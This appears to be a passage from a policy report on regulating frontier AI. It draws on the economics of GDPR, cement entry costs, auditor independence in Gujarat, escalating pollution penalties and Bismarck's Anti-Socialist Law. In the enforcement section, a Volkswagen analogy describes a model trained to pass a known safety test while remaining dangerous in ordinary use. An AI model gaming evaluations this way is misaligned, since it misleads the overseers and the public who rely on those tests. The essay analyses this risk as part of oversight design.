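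That estimate assumes that the GDPR caused the decline, which critics at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute. They point out that Google was removing many apps from its store at the time. In December 2017 it had announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR deadline. Apple's store had always removed outdated apps, and its number of apps stayed level in the quarter when the GDPR took effect.

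Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought that the relevant changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. Their other evidence doesn't show clearly whether the GDPR or Google was the cause. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, and the apps that left had received fewer updates, but a Google purge of intrusive and outdated apps would produce the same pattern. Of the apps made in the EU, 42% left within a year, compared with 38% to 50% of those made in six distant countries, such as Japan and India. They took this to mean that the GDPR affected the whole world, but one would also expect similar exit rates across countries if Google was the cause.

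The evidence on new apps is better. Entry fell by about half in Apple's store as well, and Google's purge can't explain that. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but the claim that it drove out a third of existing ones looks doubtful. The study did not measure whether the largest app makers gained market share.

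### Cement plants and the cost of entry

Cement is a closer comparison for frontier AI than apps are, because apps are cheap to make and cement plants are expensive to build. Cement is also heavy and costly to transport, so a few plants serve each US region. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied these plants before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which tightened federal control of air pollution.

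Researchers usually estimate the cost of such a law by adding up what existing plants spend on equipment and paperwork. Ryan instead modelled firms that decide whether to build, expand or close a plant while anticipating what their rivals will do, and he inferred the firms' costs from their actual decisions. His main finding was that the amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, which is the money a new firm cannot recover if it fails.

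An invented example shows why this can help existing firms. A firm plans to build a plant that would cost $200 million and earn $210 million over its life. Then a rule adds $15 million to the cost of opening a plant, and the firm drops the plan. The same rule costs the owner of an existing plant nearby $5 million, but the new plant would have cut that owner's profits by $20 million, so the owner comes out $15 million ahead.

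Ryan estimated the total loss in the cement market at between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An analysis that ignored entry would have missed the harm to buyers and wrongly concluded that the amendments hurt existing producers. His figures leave out the value of cleaner air, so they don't show that the amendments were a mistake. They also depend on his model, because he could not observe the cost of entry and had to infer it.

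### Firm size and new businesses

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates what share of their wage bill American employers spent on compliance work between 2002 and 2014, using data on occupations and the tasks each involves. The average was 1.34%. The share was highest for employers with around 500 workers and lower for both smaller and larger ones, whereas entirely fixed compliance costs would weigh most on the smallest firms.

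Exemptions and lighter enforcement could explain why the smallest employers spend less on compliance, and economies of scale why the largest do. But the estimates cover only the employer's own staff, so they would understate the costs of a small firm that pays an outside lawyer to handle its compliance.

Exemptions have a drawback too, as the invented $500 million revenue threshold in the discussion of theory suggested. There is real data on this from France, where many labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size, and that firms there responded less than others when demand for their products grew. An innovation that makes a firm grow past 50 employees also subjects it to the extra rules, so some firms seem to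 have decided that the innovation wasn't worth it.

"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" estimates that French labor regulations that apply to firms with 50 or more employees reduce innovation in France by between 5% and 6%. Nearly all of the loss was in incremental improvements. A firm with a radical invention expects to grow far beyond 50 employees, so the added cost of reaching that size has little effect on its decisions. Thresholds should have similarly little effect on fast-growing AI developers.

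Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, found that regulation does not explain why Americans start fewer businesses than they did a few decades ago. They measured how heavily federal rules bind each industry by searching the text of the regulations for words such as "shall" and "must", and compared the results with rates of business formation. If regulation generally protected established firms, it ought to help explain the decline.

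This is good evidence against the general claim that more rules mean fewer new firms, but weaker evidence about the effect of any one rule. A count of restrictive words gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a ruinous one, and the measure leaves out state and local rules. An average across the whole economy also might not show the effect of a single law, such as the one that raised entry costs in cement.

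### Which firms ask for regulation

Firms' lobbying is indirect evidence of who gains from a rule, since firms presumably know something about this. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models an industry whose products harm people other than their buyers. Firms differ in productivity, and each can lobby for stricter or looser rules. A rule raises the cost of each unit and the fixed cost of operating. Under some conditions the largest firms gain from the rule, as in Salop and Scheffman's model, and so have a reason to lobby for it.

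ProMarket illustrates the idea with a 2009 bill that gave the US Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the industry's dominant firm, was the bill's loudest supporter, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The fiercest opponents included R.J. Reynolds, the country's second-largest cigarette maker. Large companies were therefore on both sides, and a similar split could appear among frontier developers, all of which are large.

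Macedoni and Weinberger also examined lobbying by American businesses from 1999 to 2020. According to Klement's summary, *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, about two-thirds of the reports with a clear position supported the regulation. Larger firms and those with a larger market share were more likely to support it.

This pattern fits the theory that leaders use rules against their rivals, but it has other possible explanations. A large firm may support a bill because it expects some law to pass and wants to shape the details. It may already meet the standard, or have more to lose from an accident that damages the whole industry's reputation. A firm that expects to gain from a rule can also be wrong, so lobbying records that show which firms wanted a rule can't show how it affected competition.

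### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR could raise concentration by 17% because websites had so many small vendors to drop. There are only about five frontier developers. On Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power, a similar rise in the concentration index, from about 2,200 to about 2,600, would require the smallest developer, SpaceXAI, to leave and the others to take over its share in proportion to their size. A rule could have that effect only by removing one of the best-funded companies in the world or stopping another from joining them.

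Ordinary compliance costs are unlikely to do either, since they are small next to the cost of training a frontier model. A rule that makes investors nervous might hurt a newcomer more than compliance costs would, because a new frontier developer must raise billions before it earns much. Johnson and colleagues cite research by Jia, Jin and Wagman, who found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell when the GDPR took effect.

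Evidence from the cement industry suggests that rules can protect incumbents even where entry was already expensive. But a cement plant lasts for decades, and its owner pays the cost of entry once. AI developers must keep replacing their models, so a licence for each new model would burden incumbents repeatedly. The comparison with cement applies better to a licence that a company obtains once and keeps, or to limits on building data centres, which would favour companies that had already built them.

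Businesses that buy AI could drop suppliers as the websites did. If a law makes a bank or a hospital liable for the model it uses, its lawyers may tell it to keep one or two famous suppliers and drop the less familiar ones. In 2018 the largest cuts came in advertising, where sites used more than four vendors on average and could easily do without one. Many businesses likewise buy from several AI developers. Small developers and companies that host open-weight models would probably lose customers, and this could happen within days of a deadline without any of them going bankrupt. The shift might also fade if regulators then did nothing.

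Five developers are too few for a statistical study, but researchers could test this on their business customers, who number in the hundreds of thousands. They could record which models a large sample of businesses use, starting at least a year before an AI law's deadline. They would then have the earlier trend that Johnson and colleagues lacked.

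## When enforcement changes what firms do

Deterrence is a change in behavior caused by the expected penalty for breaking a rule. If websites went back to adding vendors after the GDPR deadline because no fines had come, they were responding more to the expected penalty than to the law itself. Researchers have studied deterrence closely in pollution control, where they can compare a factory's measured emissions with what its auditor reports.

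### The deterrence calculation

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. He assumed that people break a law if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Let Y be the income from an offence, p the chance of punishment, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value that the offender puts on any given sum. Then

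expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. The firm complies when the expected penalty, pf, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, Y. A 10% chance of a $500 million fine is an expected penalty of $50 million, which deters a firm that would gain $40 million but not one that would gain $60 million.

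A regulator could deter the second firm by raising the fine above $600 million or the chance of punishment above 12%. The two are equivalent in the formula. Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability mattered more, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. Bankruptcy may be one reason in the case of companies. A start-up with $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so a 10% chance of a fine gives it an expected loss of at most $20 million, however large the fine is.

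Delay also weakens a fine. If the firm would pay the $500 million only after five years of appeals, and it discounts future money at 10% a year, the expected penalty falls from $50 million to $31 million. The firm that would gain $40 million by breaking the rule then has a reason to break it.

This version of the formula leaves out several things. A firm that commits a violation can lose its reputation and therefore its customers, and an order to shut down can cost it more than any fine. The formula also treats the firm as one decision-maker, although the company pays the fine and the manager who made the decision may have collected a bonus and left. Personal liability, such as a fine or prison sentence for the manager, changes the manager's own incentives.

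Managers' norms also affect whether firms comply. Many managers would obey a law without working out the odds of being caught, and some would evade a rule they thought pointless even if they would probably be caught. Becker's formula has a catch-all term that includes a person's willingness to break the law, but a regulator can't look up its value for a particular company. The formula is therefore better at showing whether a change in enforcement would raise or lower compliance than at predicting which firms will comply.

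### Auditors who do not depend on their clients

The chance of punishment depends on whether the regulator learns about violations, and many regulators rely on private auditors to find them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether such auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tell the truth. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

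Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

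The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a reformed system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
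- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. The clearest results are for particulates, which are fine particles of dust and soot:

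| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have picked numbers slightly below the limit, which made plants appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

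The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that hired them directly, so the reform worked by changing auditors' incentives rather than by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11, although the extreme readings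 were probably genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement appears to have come from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained above the limit. Becker's calculation can explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times. Slightly dirty plants therefore had little to fear from an honest report, unlike very dirty ones.

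Better audits worked partly because the board already imposed serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten at least once. Where a regulator ignored audit reports, more accurate reports would probably have changed little.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They also argue that some of the changes would fail alone. An auditor who was paid more but never re-checked could go on inventing numbers. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have begun to collude with the colleges that re-checked them.

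### Why more inspections did little

The same team concurrently tested the more obvious remedy of sending government inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the regulator doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the rest.

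The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. These inspections were assigned at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, it concentrated on the plants it suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

An invented example shows why the choice of plant matters. Suppose closure would cost any plant $20,000. An inspection leads to closure 5% of the time at a plant slightly over the limit and 70% of the time at one far over it. It would cost the first plant $5,000 to comply and the second $20,000:

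| | Expected penalty, one inspection | Expected penalty, two inspections | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly over the limit | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Far over the limit | $14,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |

A second inspection persuades the very dirty plant to clean up but makes no difference to the plant that is only slightly over the limit. If most plants are only slightly over, a regulator that sends its extra inspectors at random will waste most of their visits.

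Duflo and colleagues modeled the regulator's choices to measure the effect of targeting inspections. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This figure depends on the model, while the finding that doubling inspections did little comes directly from the experiment. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so even targeted inspections could have achieved more with better monitoring.

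Random assignment helped with auditors because it broke their financial tie to the plant, but it didn't help with inspections because it ignored what the regulator knew about which plants were dirty. For AI, this is an argument for letting chance or an outside body choose who audits a developer, while the regulator decides which developers and models to examine most closely.

### Penalties that rise for repeat violators

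A regulator can also target its penalties by treating repeat violators more harshly. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels some plants "high priority violators" and subjects them to more frequent inspections and larger fines until they fix the problem.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018), a working paper, describes how this affected a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 workers wrongly left a valve closed, a pipe leaked benzene, and the refinery received the high-priority label. The next year it had a minor release, of a kind it had had before, and the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it lost the label in 2013.

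Raising the fine for repeat violations can produce the same conduct with fewer fines. Suppose a plant discovers a fault through its first violation. A repair would cost $90,000, and without it the plant expects three more violations. At a flat fine of $20,000 per violation, those three would cost $60,000, so the plant doesn't make the repair and pays $80,000 in total fines. If the fine is instead $5,000 for a first violation and $40,000 for each later one, the three would cost $120,000, so the plant makes the repair and pays only $5,000 in fines.

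A flat fine of just over $30,000 would also prompt the repair, but it would cost every plant that had a single accident six times as much. The difference matters to regulators who dislike imposing large fines or can't tell in advance which plants can comply cheaply. But the threat must be credible, because a plant that expects another $5,000 fine won't make the repair. The regulator must also lift the extra scrutiny after the repair, or the plant gains less by making it.

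The researchers estimated the value of escalation using more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of inspections, fines and investments at American industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. They inferred the cost of each type of penalty from how willing plants were to invest to avoid it. In the working paper, the high-priority label alone cost the average plant as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter. Blundell and colleagues suggest that the label may damage a plant's reputation and its relations with its neighbours, both among the costs that the simple deterrence formula omits.

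*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, and keeping damage at its actual level would require 519% more in fines. These estimates come from simulating a system the EPA has never tried, and they assume that plants respond to future penalties as modeled. In the earlier working paper's simulations, steeper escalation than the EPA already used would have achieved little more.

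Shimshack and Ward found in a 2008 study, cited by Blundell and colleagues, that stricter enforcement can lead even law-abiding plants to cut their emissions further. One likely reason is that emissions vary from day to day, so a plant that fears penalties keeps a margin below the limit. A count of violations can therefore understate what enforcement achieves. But the evidence is far from complete. In a 2014 survey of environmental enforcement, Shimshack called the subject "both understudied and controversial".

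### Enforcement inside an AI developer

A firm can also improve the quantity that a regulator measures without reducing the harm. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The EPA announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do well on a known safety test while leaving it dangerous in ordinary use.

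Taken together, these cases suggest that enforcement changes conduct when four conditions hold:

- Someone outside the firm can observe the conduct itself, including when the firm doesn't expect a test.
- The auditors' income does not depend on pleasing the firm they audit.
- Penalties rise for firms that keep offending, and firms believe that the regulator will impose them.
- The regulator can tell serious breaches from trivial ones.

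All four are easier to meet for an AI model on sale than for one that a developer is still training or uses only in its own work. Customers and researchers can test a product whenever they like, but only the developer's staff and outsiders they let in can test an internal model.

Independent auditing is probably the easiest condition to create, because the main obstacle in Gujarat was who paid the auditors. If auditing a frontier developer costs $20 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, a central fund for five developers would need $100 million a year, which they could easily afford. Finding independent experts is harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. An auditor who wants a job at the company has a conflict of interest no matter who pays for the audit. Anyone judging the licensed assessors in a proposed US federal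 bill would need to ask who pays them and where they have worked or hope to work.

Duflo and colleagues also noted that it may be better to assign auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's affairs. That would suit AI developers, whose systems are complicated, but it would also give auditors and staff more time to become friendly.

Serious breaches are harder to tell from trivial ones in AI than in pollution control. The Gujarat board had a numerical limit for each pollutant, so a plant emitting ten times the limit was plainly worse than one emitting 1.2 times. Most AI risks have no comparable scale. A developer that files a safety report two weeks late has broken a rule but may have harmed nobody, while one that files on time may have overlooked a dangerous ability in its model. A regulator that can't rank such cases will tend to pursue the breaches that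 are easiest to prove, such as late paperwork.

Observation looks like the hardest condition to meet. An inspector can take a sample from a factory's chimney or outlet pipe, but what a developer does with an internal model appears mainly in records on its own computers. Outsiders may be able to tell from a data centre's electricity use that its chips are busy, but not what the developer is training or which safety tests it has skipped.

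Re-checks of AI models could be more precise than the re-checks of factory emissions in Gujarat, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model and a second auditor can repeat the first one's tests on it. A factory's emissions have changed by the time a second inspector arrives. The added precision depends on the developer handing over the right copy and on the tests measuring something that matters.

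Employees could also make secret violations risky. Suppose 20 people know about a violation and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure could be much lower, because colleagues influence one another and may own shares that would lose value if the violation became public. Even so, legal protection for whistleblowers might raise the chance of detection more cheaply than extra inspectors would.

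The chance of detection matters so much because the gains from breaking a rule can be very large. A developer with revenue of $80 billion a year takes in about $1.5 billion a week. If skipping a required test let it release a new model two weeks early and raised sales by 5% over those weeks, it would take in about $150 million more. At a 10% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to remove that gain. At a 1% chance, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion. That is nearly a fifth of annual revenue, well above the single-digit percentages at which the EU's AI Act caps fines.

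Escalating penalties could reduce the fine needed for minor or repeated violations. But they work by punishing a first offence lightly, which is acceptable for a small leak at a refinery. If an internal model could cause severe and irreversible harm, a regulator can't wait for a second offence. It would have to act on warning signs such as a skipped test or a concealed result, and someone would again have to notice them.

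## The German Anti-Socialist Law of 1878 to 1890

Pollution regulators want factories to keep running within limits, but governments that restrict political movements have often wanted to destroy them. Where elections continue, the results show how much support a movement still has. Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire, tried to crush the country's socialists with the Anti-Socialist Law, in force from 1878 to 1890. In the last election under the law, the socialists won more votes than any other party. Many historians have concluded that the law caused a backlash that increased support for the socialists.

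### What the law banned and what it left open

Germany's two socialist parties merged in 1875 into what later became the Social Democratic Party. The new party wanted practical reforms, such as a ten-hour working day, but also the end of capitalism. In May and June 1878 two men tried to kill Emperor Wilhelm I. Bismarck blamed the socialists, although he knew they were not responsible, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' English translation of the law, *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*. He called an election, which produced a more conservative parliament, and it passed the law in October.

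The law prohibited associations, meetings and publications that sought to overthrow the existing order through socialist activity. Members of a banned association risked up to three months in prison, and its leaders and speakers risked up to a year. The police imposed the bans, which stayed in force during any appeal. Within a year the authorities had banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications, according to *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting, 2025).

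The police could also expel leaders from their home districts. A court could authorise this as an extra penalty for professional agitators who broke the law. In places where the government declared public safety to be at risk, the police could expel anyone they considered dangerous, even without a conviction.

But the law did not apply to parliamentary elections. Socialists could still stand as individuals, and most men over 25 could vote for them. Even in the places with the tightest rules, meetings for an announced election did not need police permission. Bielefeld (2023) writes in *Political Participation and Representation in Non-Democracies* that newspapers reported the speeches of members of parliament, and that immunity from prosecution and free train travel helped members coordinate the illegal party across the country.

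German courts sentenced about 1,500 people under the law to a total of more than 800 years in prison, an average of a little over six months each. That is roughly one prisoner for every 200 people who voted socialist in 1881. In Becker's deterrence formula, organisers faced a real expected penalty under this law, while people who only voted socialist faced none.

### Rising votes and the traditional verdict

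German History in Documents and Images' *Election Results in Overview* gives the socialists' results:

| Election | Votes | Share of vote | Seats (of 397) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 493,000 | 9.1% | 12 |
| 1878 (before the law) | 437,000 | 7.6% | 9 |
| 1881 | 312,000 | 6.1% | 12 |
| 1884 | 550,000 | 9.7% | 24 |
| 1887 | 763,000 | 10.1% | 11 |
| 1890 | 1,427,000 | 19.7% | 35 |

The socialist vote fell in the first election under the law and then more than quadrupled over the next nine years. Seats did not change in proportion to votes, because each district elected one member by majority. In 1887 the socialists gained more than 200,000 votes but lost 13 seats.

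Officials who saw the law at work thought it strengthened the party. Hans Hermann von Berlepsch governed the industrial district of Düsseldorf from 1884 to 1889. In his memoirs, excerpted in German History in Documents and Images' *Retrospective Judgment of a District Governor*, he wrote that repression had made workers far more bitter and turned every persecuted agitator into a martyr. Berlin's police chief reported while the law was in force that it gave the socialists "a valuable means of agitation". Later historians mostly agreed. Hans-Ulrich Wehler argued that the law increased solidarity among socialist voters, and Thomas Nipperdey argued that it made them enemies of the state.

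These witnesses deserve some weight, especially the officials, who had no wish to flatter the socialists. But they saw only what happened under the law, and the party had already been growing before it. The party's share of the vote rose by about 1 percentage point a year from 1871 to 1877, by 0.8 points a year from 1877 to 1890, and by 0.7 points a year from 1890 to 1912, after the law ended. By these figures, persecution did not speed up the party's growth. But measured from its low point in 1881, the party's share rose by 1.5 points a year until 1890, so the conclusion can depend on the starting date.

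Germany was also industrialising, which increased the number of likely socialist voters. According to Kersting's figures, employment grew by 57% in metalworking and machinery and by 81% in chemicals between 1882 and 1895, but by only 8% in textiles. This growth can't fully explain the rise in the socialist vote, which nearly tripled between 1877 and 1890. A larger share of workers must have been voting socialist, but the totals don't show whether persecution was the reason.

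### Comparing districts

Several researchers have therefore compared places where the authorities used the law heavily with places where they used it less. Their results differ, partly because they measure different kinds of repression.

Thomson (2021), in *Authoritarian Repression and Electoral Opposition*, used difference-in-differences to study the expulsion of leaders, which happened at different times and more often in some places than others. Expulsions reduced the socialist vote, but each further expulsion reduced it by less than the one before, and the effect weakened after the first election that followed.

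According to Bielefeld, six cities expelled socialists, so Thomson's result rests on few places. It might also overstate the effect if expelled leaders campaigned in their new homes and raised the vote in the comparison districts.

*The persistent electoral effects of the German Anti-Socialist Laws (1878-1890)*, a conference paper by Flügel, Haffert and Könneke, maps more than 2,000 bans on socialist associations and publications. It finds that the party's share of the vote grew most in the districts where repression was most intense. This supports the traditional verdict, but the police may have issued the most bans where the party was already growing fastest.

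Bielefeld tried to deal with that problem by counting the publications that each police authority banned between elections and linking the counts to results in all 397 electoral districts. A ban applied throughout the empire, whichever authority issued it, so the count doesn't show where people lost access to a newspaper. She used the count as a sign of how hard the local police were pursuing socialists, and found that authorities that banned more publications also imposed more days in prison.

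In districts where police had banned anything since the last election, the socialist vote share was 1.2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. This estimate adjusts for the party's strength before 1878 and for how many of the banned publications came from the area. The socialist share had not been rising faster in the more censored districts before the law, and its lead there faded after the law lapsed. Bielefeld found no significant effect on turnout or on the socialists' chance of winning a seat.

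Her result is better evidence of backlash than the rising national vote, but police might still have reacted to local changes that she couldn't observe. The effect is also small compared with the 13.6-point rise in the socialists' national vote share between 1881 and 1890.

Kersting used a simpler measure, whether the authorities had banned at least one socialist organisation in a constituency. They had done so in 30 of the 229 constituencies in Prussia, the largest German state. He found no evidence that the bans reduced the party's vote there, and some evidence that they increased it.

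Timing can explain much of this disagreement. Suppose the socialists have 10% of the vote in each of two towns. The police in one town expel the party's leaders and ban its clubs, and at the next election the party falls to 7% there while holding its 10% in the other. Nine years later it has 24% in the first town and 20% in the second. A study of the first election would find that repression lowered the party's share by 3 points, a study of the whole period would find that it raised the share by 4, and both would describe the towns correctly.

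The type of repression probably matters too. An expulsion removes a particular speaker or organiser just before an election, whereas a ban on a singing club leaves its members in town, still able to vote and with a new grievance.

*A theory of the adverse effects of repression* (Mankat and Theocharopoulos, 2026) gives another reason why wider repression may fail. It shows that a government that represses as much as it can may reduce its own chance of staying in power if a united opposition would be dangerous and the opposition's factions are patient. The German socialists roughly fit that description. They had belonged to two rival parties until 1875 and still disagreed about reform and revolution, so a common enemy may have helped hold them together.

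None of the district studies can measure an effect that was the same everywhere. If the law angered or frightened workers equally throughout Germany, comparing districts would not show it. The claim that persecution built the party nationally therefore remains plausible but unproven.

### Bismarck's attempt to win workers over

Bismarck also tried accommodation, which means adopting part of a rival's programme to win over its supporters. His government introduced health insurance for industrial workers in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age insurance in 1889. The health insurance paid for doctors and medicine and gave sick workers at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers paid the rest.

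Political scientists disagree about when accommodation works. Some expect voters to credit the government, which has more experience making laws and can reach more people. Others expect voters to credit the party that cared about the issue first, because the government's change of position looks insincere.

Kersting tested this by comparing constituencies where the reform covered many new people with constituencies where it covered few, while allowing for the number of industrial workers in each. About 35% of industrial workers already had health insurance through miners' guilds, factories or local funds, so the reform changed little for them. The two kinds of constituency had followed similar voting trends before the reform.

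The socialists gained more where the reform newly insured more people. Each additional percentage point of the population newly insured raised their share of the vote in 1884 by about 0.75 points. A constituency where new coverage was one standard deviation (2.15 points) higher than in another therefore gave them 1.6 points more of the vote, about 80% of their average gain of 2.05 points in Prussian constituencies between 1881 and 1884. The method captures only differences between constituencies, so this doesn't mean that the reform caused 80% of the national increase.

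The insurance began in December 1884, after that year's election, so voters were responding to a promise, and better health or higher incomes can't explain the result. Kersting thinks the socialists kept the credit for social reform. Bismarck helped them by admitting in parliament that without social democracy even his modest reforms would not exist, and the socialists quoted him in their campaigns. In 1886 the head of police listed the party's credible claim to have achieved social reform as one reason for its growing influence.

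The party also competed with the government in providing insurance. The reform allowed workers to join mutual funds instead of the other schemes, and the socialists held more than 1,000 events to promote these funds. About 800,000 workers, almost a fifth of all those insured, belonged to one in 1885, although employers paid nothing towards the funds. *Welfare Reform and Repression in an Autocracy* (Kersting 2022), an earlier version of the study, adds that the party evaded repression by moving its activity elsewhere.

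Accommodation failed to take votes from the socialists. Bismarck used it alongside repression, so we can't tell from the German case how accommodation would have worked as a replacement. The reform helped the socialists slightly more in constituencies with a banned organisation, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

### Votes, organisation and radicalism

Although Bismarck was defeated at the polls, the law deprived the party of its legal newspapers, trade unions and central structure. The party survived as a network of local groups that met as singing clubs or card evenings, or joined the meetings of unrelated associations. Funerals served as rallies, and one drew as many as 20,000 people. The law also displaced the party's publishing abroad. The party printed its weekly newspaper in Switzerland and later in London, and smuggled it into Germany.

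Local groups also chose less prominent people as leaders, since the police were less likely to be watching them. Thomson found that after expulsions, local organisations became less hierarchical and ideological leadership moved to the party's members of parliament. This would explain why later expulsions did less harm, as each local leader mattered less. The party had decentralised without splitting into rival parties.

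Kersting argues that the party became more moderate. After the 1884 election, 19 of its 24 members of parliament were ready to support a government subsidy for steamship lines. The subsidy served a colonial policy that the party opposed, but it would have created work in shipyards. The dispute nearly split the party. Kersting also found that the insurance reform did not help the socialists more in places with subscribers to their illegal newspaper, which the radical wing controlled, than elsewhere. He takes this as evidence that radical activity did not drive the socialists' gains.

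Flügel and colleagues followed the districts into the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War. Districts that had seen more repression still gave more votes to the left, particularly the moderate left, but not to the Communists. If repression had permanently radicalised people, the Communists should have received more votes there too.

However, Berlepsch described growing bitterness, and in 1891, a year after the law lapsed, the party adopted a more Marxist programme, though it still included practical reforms. Workers may have grown angrier while their representatives grew more willing to bargain. Kersting calls the stronger reformist wing a success for Bismarck, despite the votes he lost.

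Socialists could still run for and sit in parliament, which may help to explain all of these changes. Workers could legally vote for the party, so repression did not have to reduce its vote. Members of parliament took charge of the party because they could speak and travel when other leaders couldn't. They also had a reason to seek compromises that they could show to voters. Some radicals saw that this threatened their position. August Bebel, the party's leader, and Friedrich Engels even thought that the defeat of several moderate candidates in 1884 would have been good for the party.

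This explanation fits the facts, but researchers can't test it within Germany. Every district had the same right to elect socialists, so there is no district without that right to compare them with.

### From a party to a company

Companies can adapt as the socialists did. If Thomson's pattern holds for them, an order against an AI developer would do most of its damage early, and a second order of the same kind would do less. An estimate based only on the first few months of lost sales would then overstate the lasting effect. A developer could also decentralise by spreading decisions among more managers or moving work to foreign subsidiaries.

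But an underground party is cheap to run. A socialist group needed a room, some pamphlets and people willing to take a risk, and it could pose as a singing club. A frontier developer needs data centres full of specialised chips, which it can't disguise. People who already run open-weight models on their own machines are closer to the socialists in this respect, because a government would have to find them one at a time.

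Backlash against restrictions is also less likely to help an AI company than it was to help the socialists. Voting socialist was free and legal, and voters didn't depend on the party for a day-to-day service. A bank that buys an AI model needs it to keep working, so it may switch suppliers after a government order even if it considers the order unjust. The socialists honoured members who went to prison, but few customers will see a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars as a martyr. Its employees might, which could matter if they are hard to replace.

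Accommodation might also have a parallel in AI. If a government turned one developer's voluntary safety practices into law, that developer could cite the law to customers as evidence that it had been right, much as the socialists quoted Bismarck. Its reputation might improve even though the law restricted it as much as its rivals.

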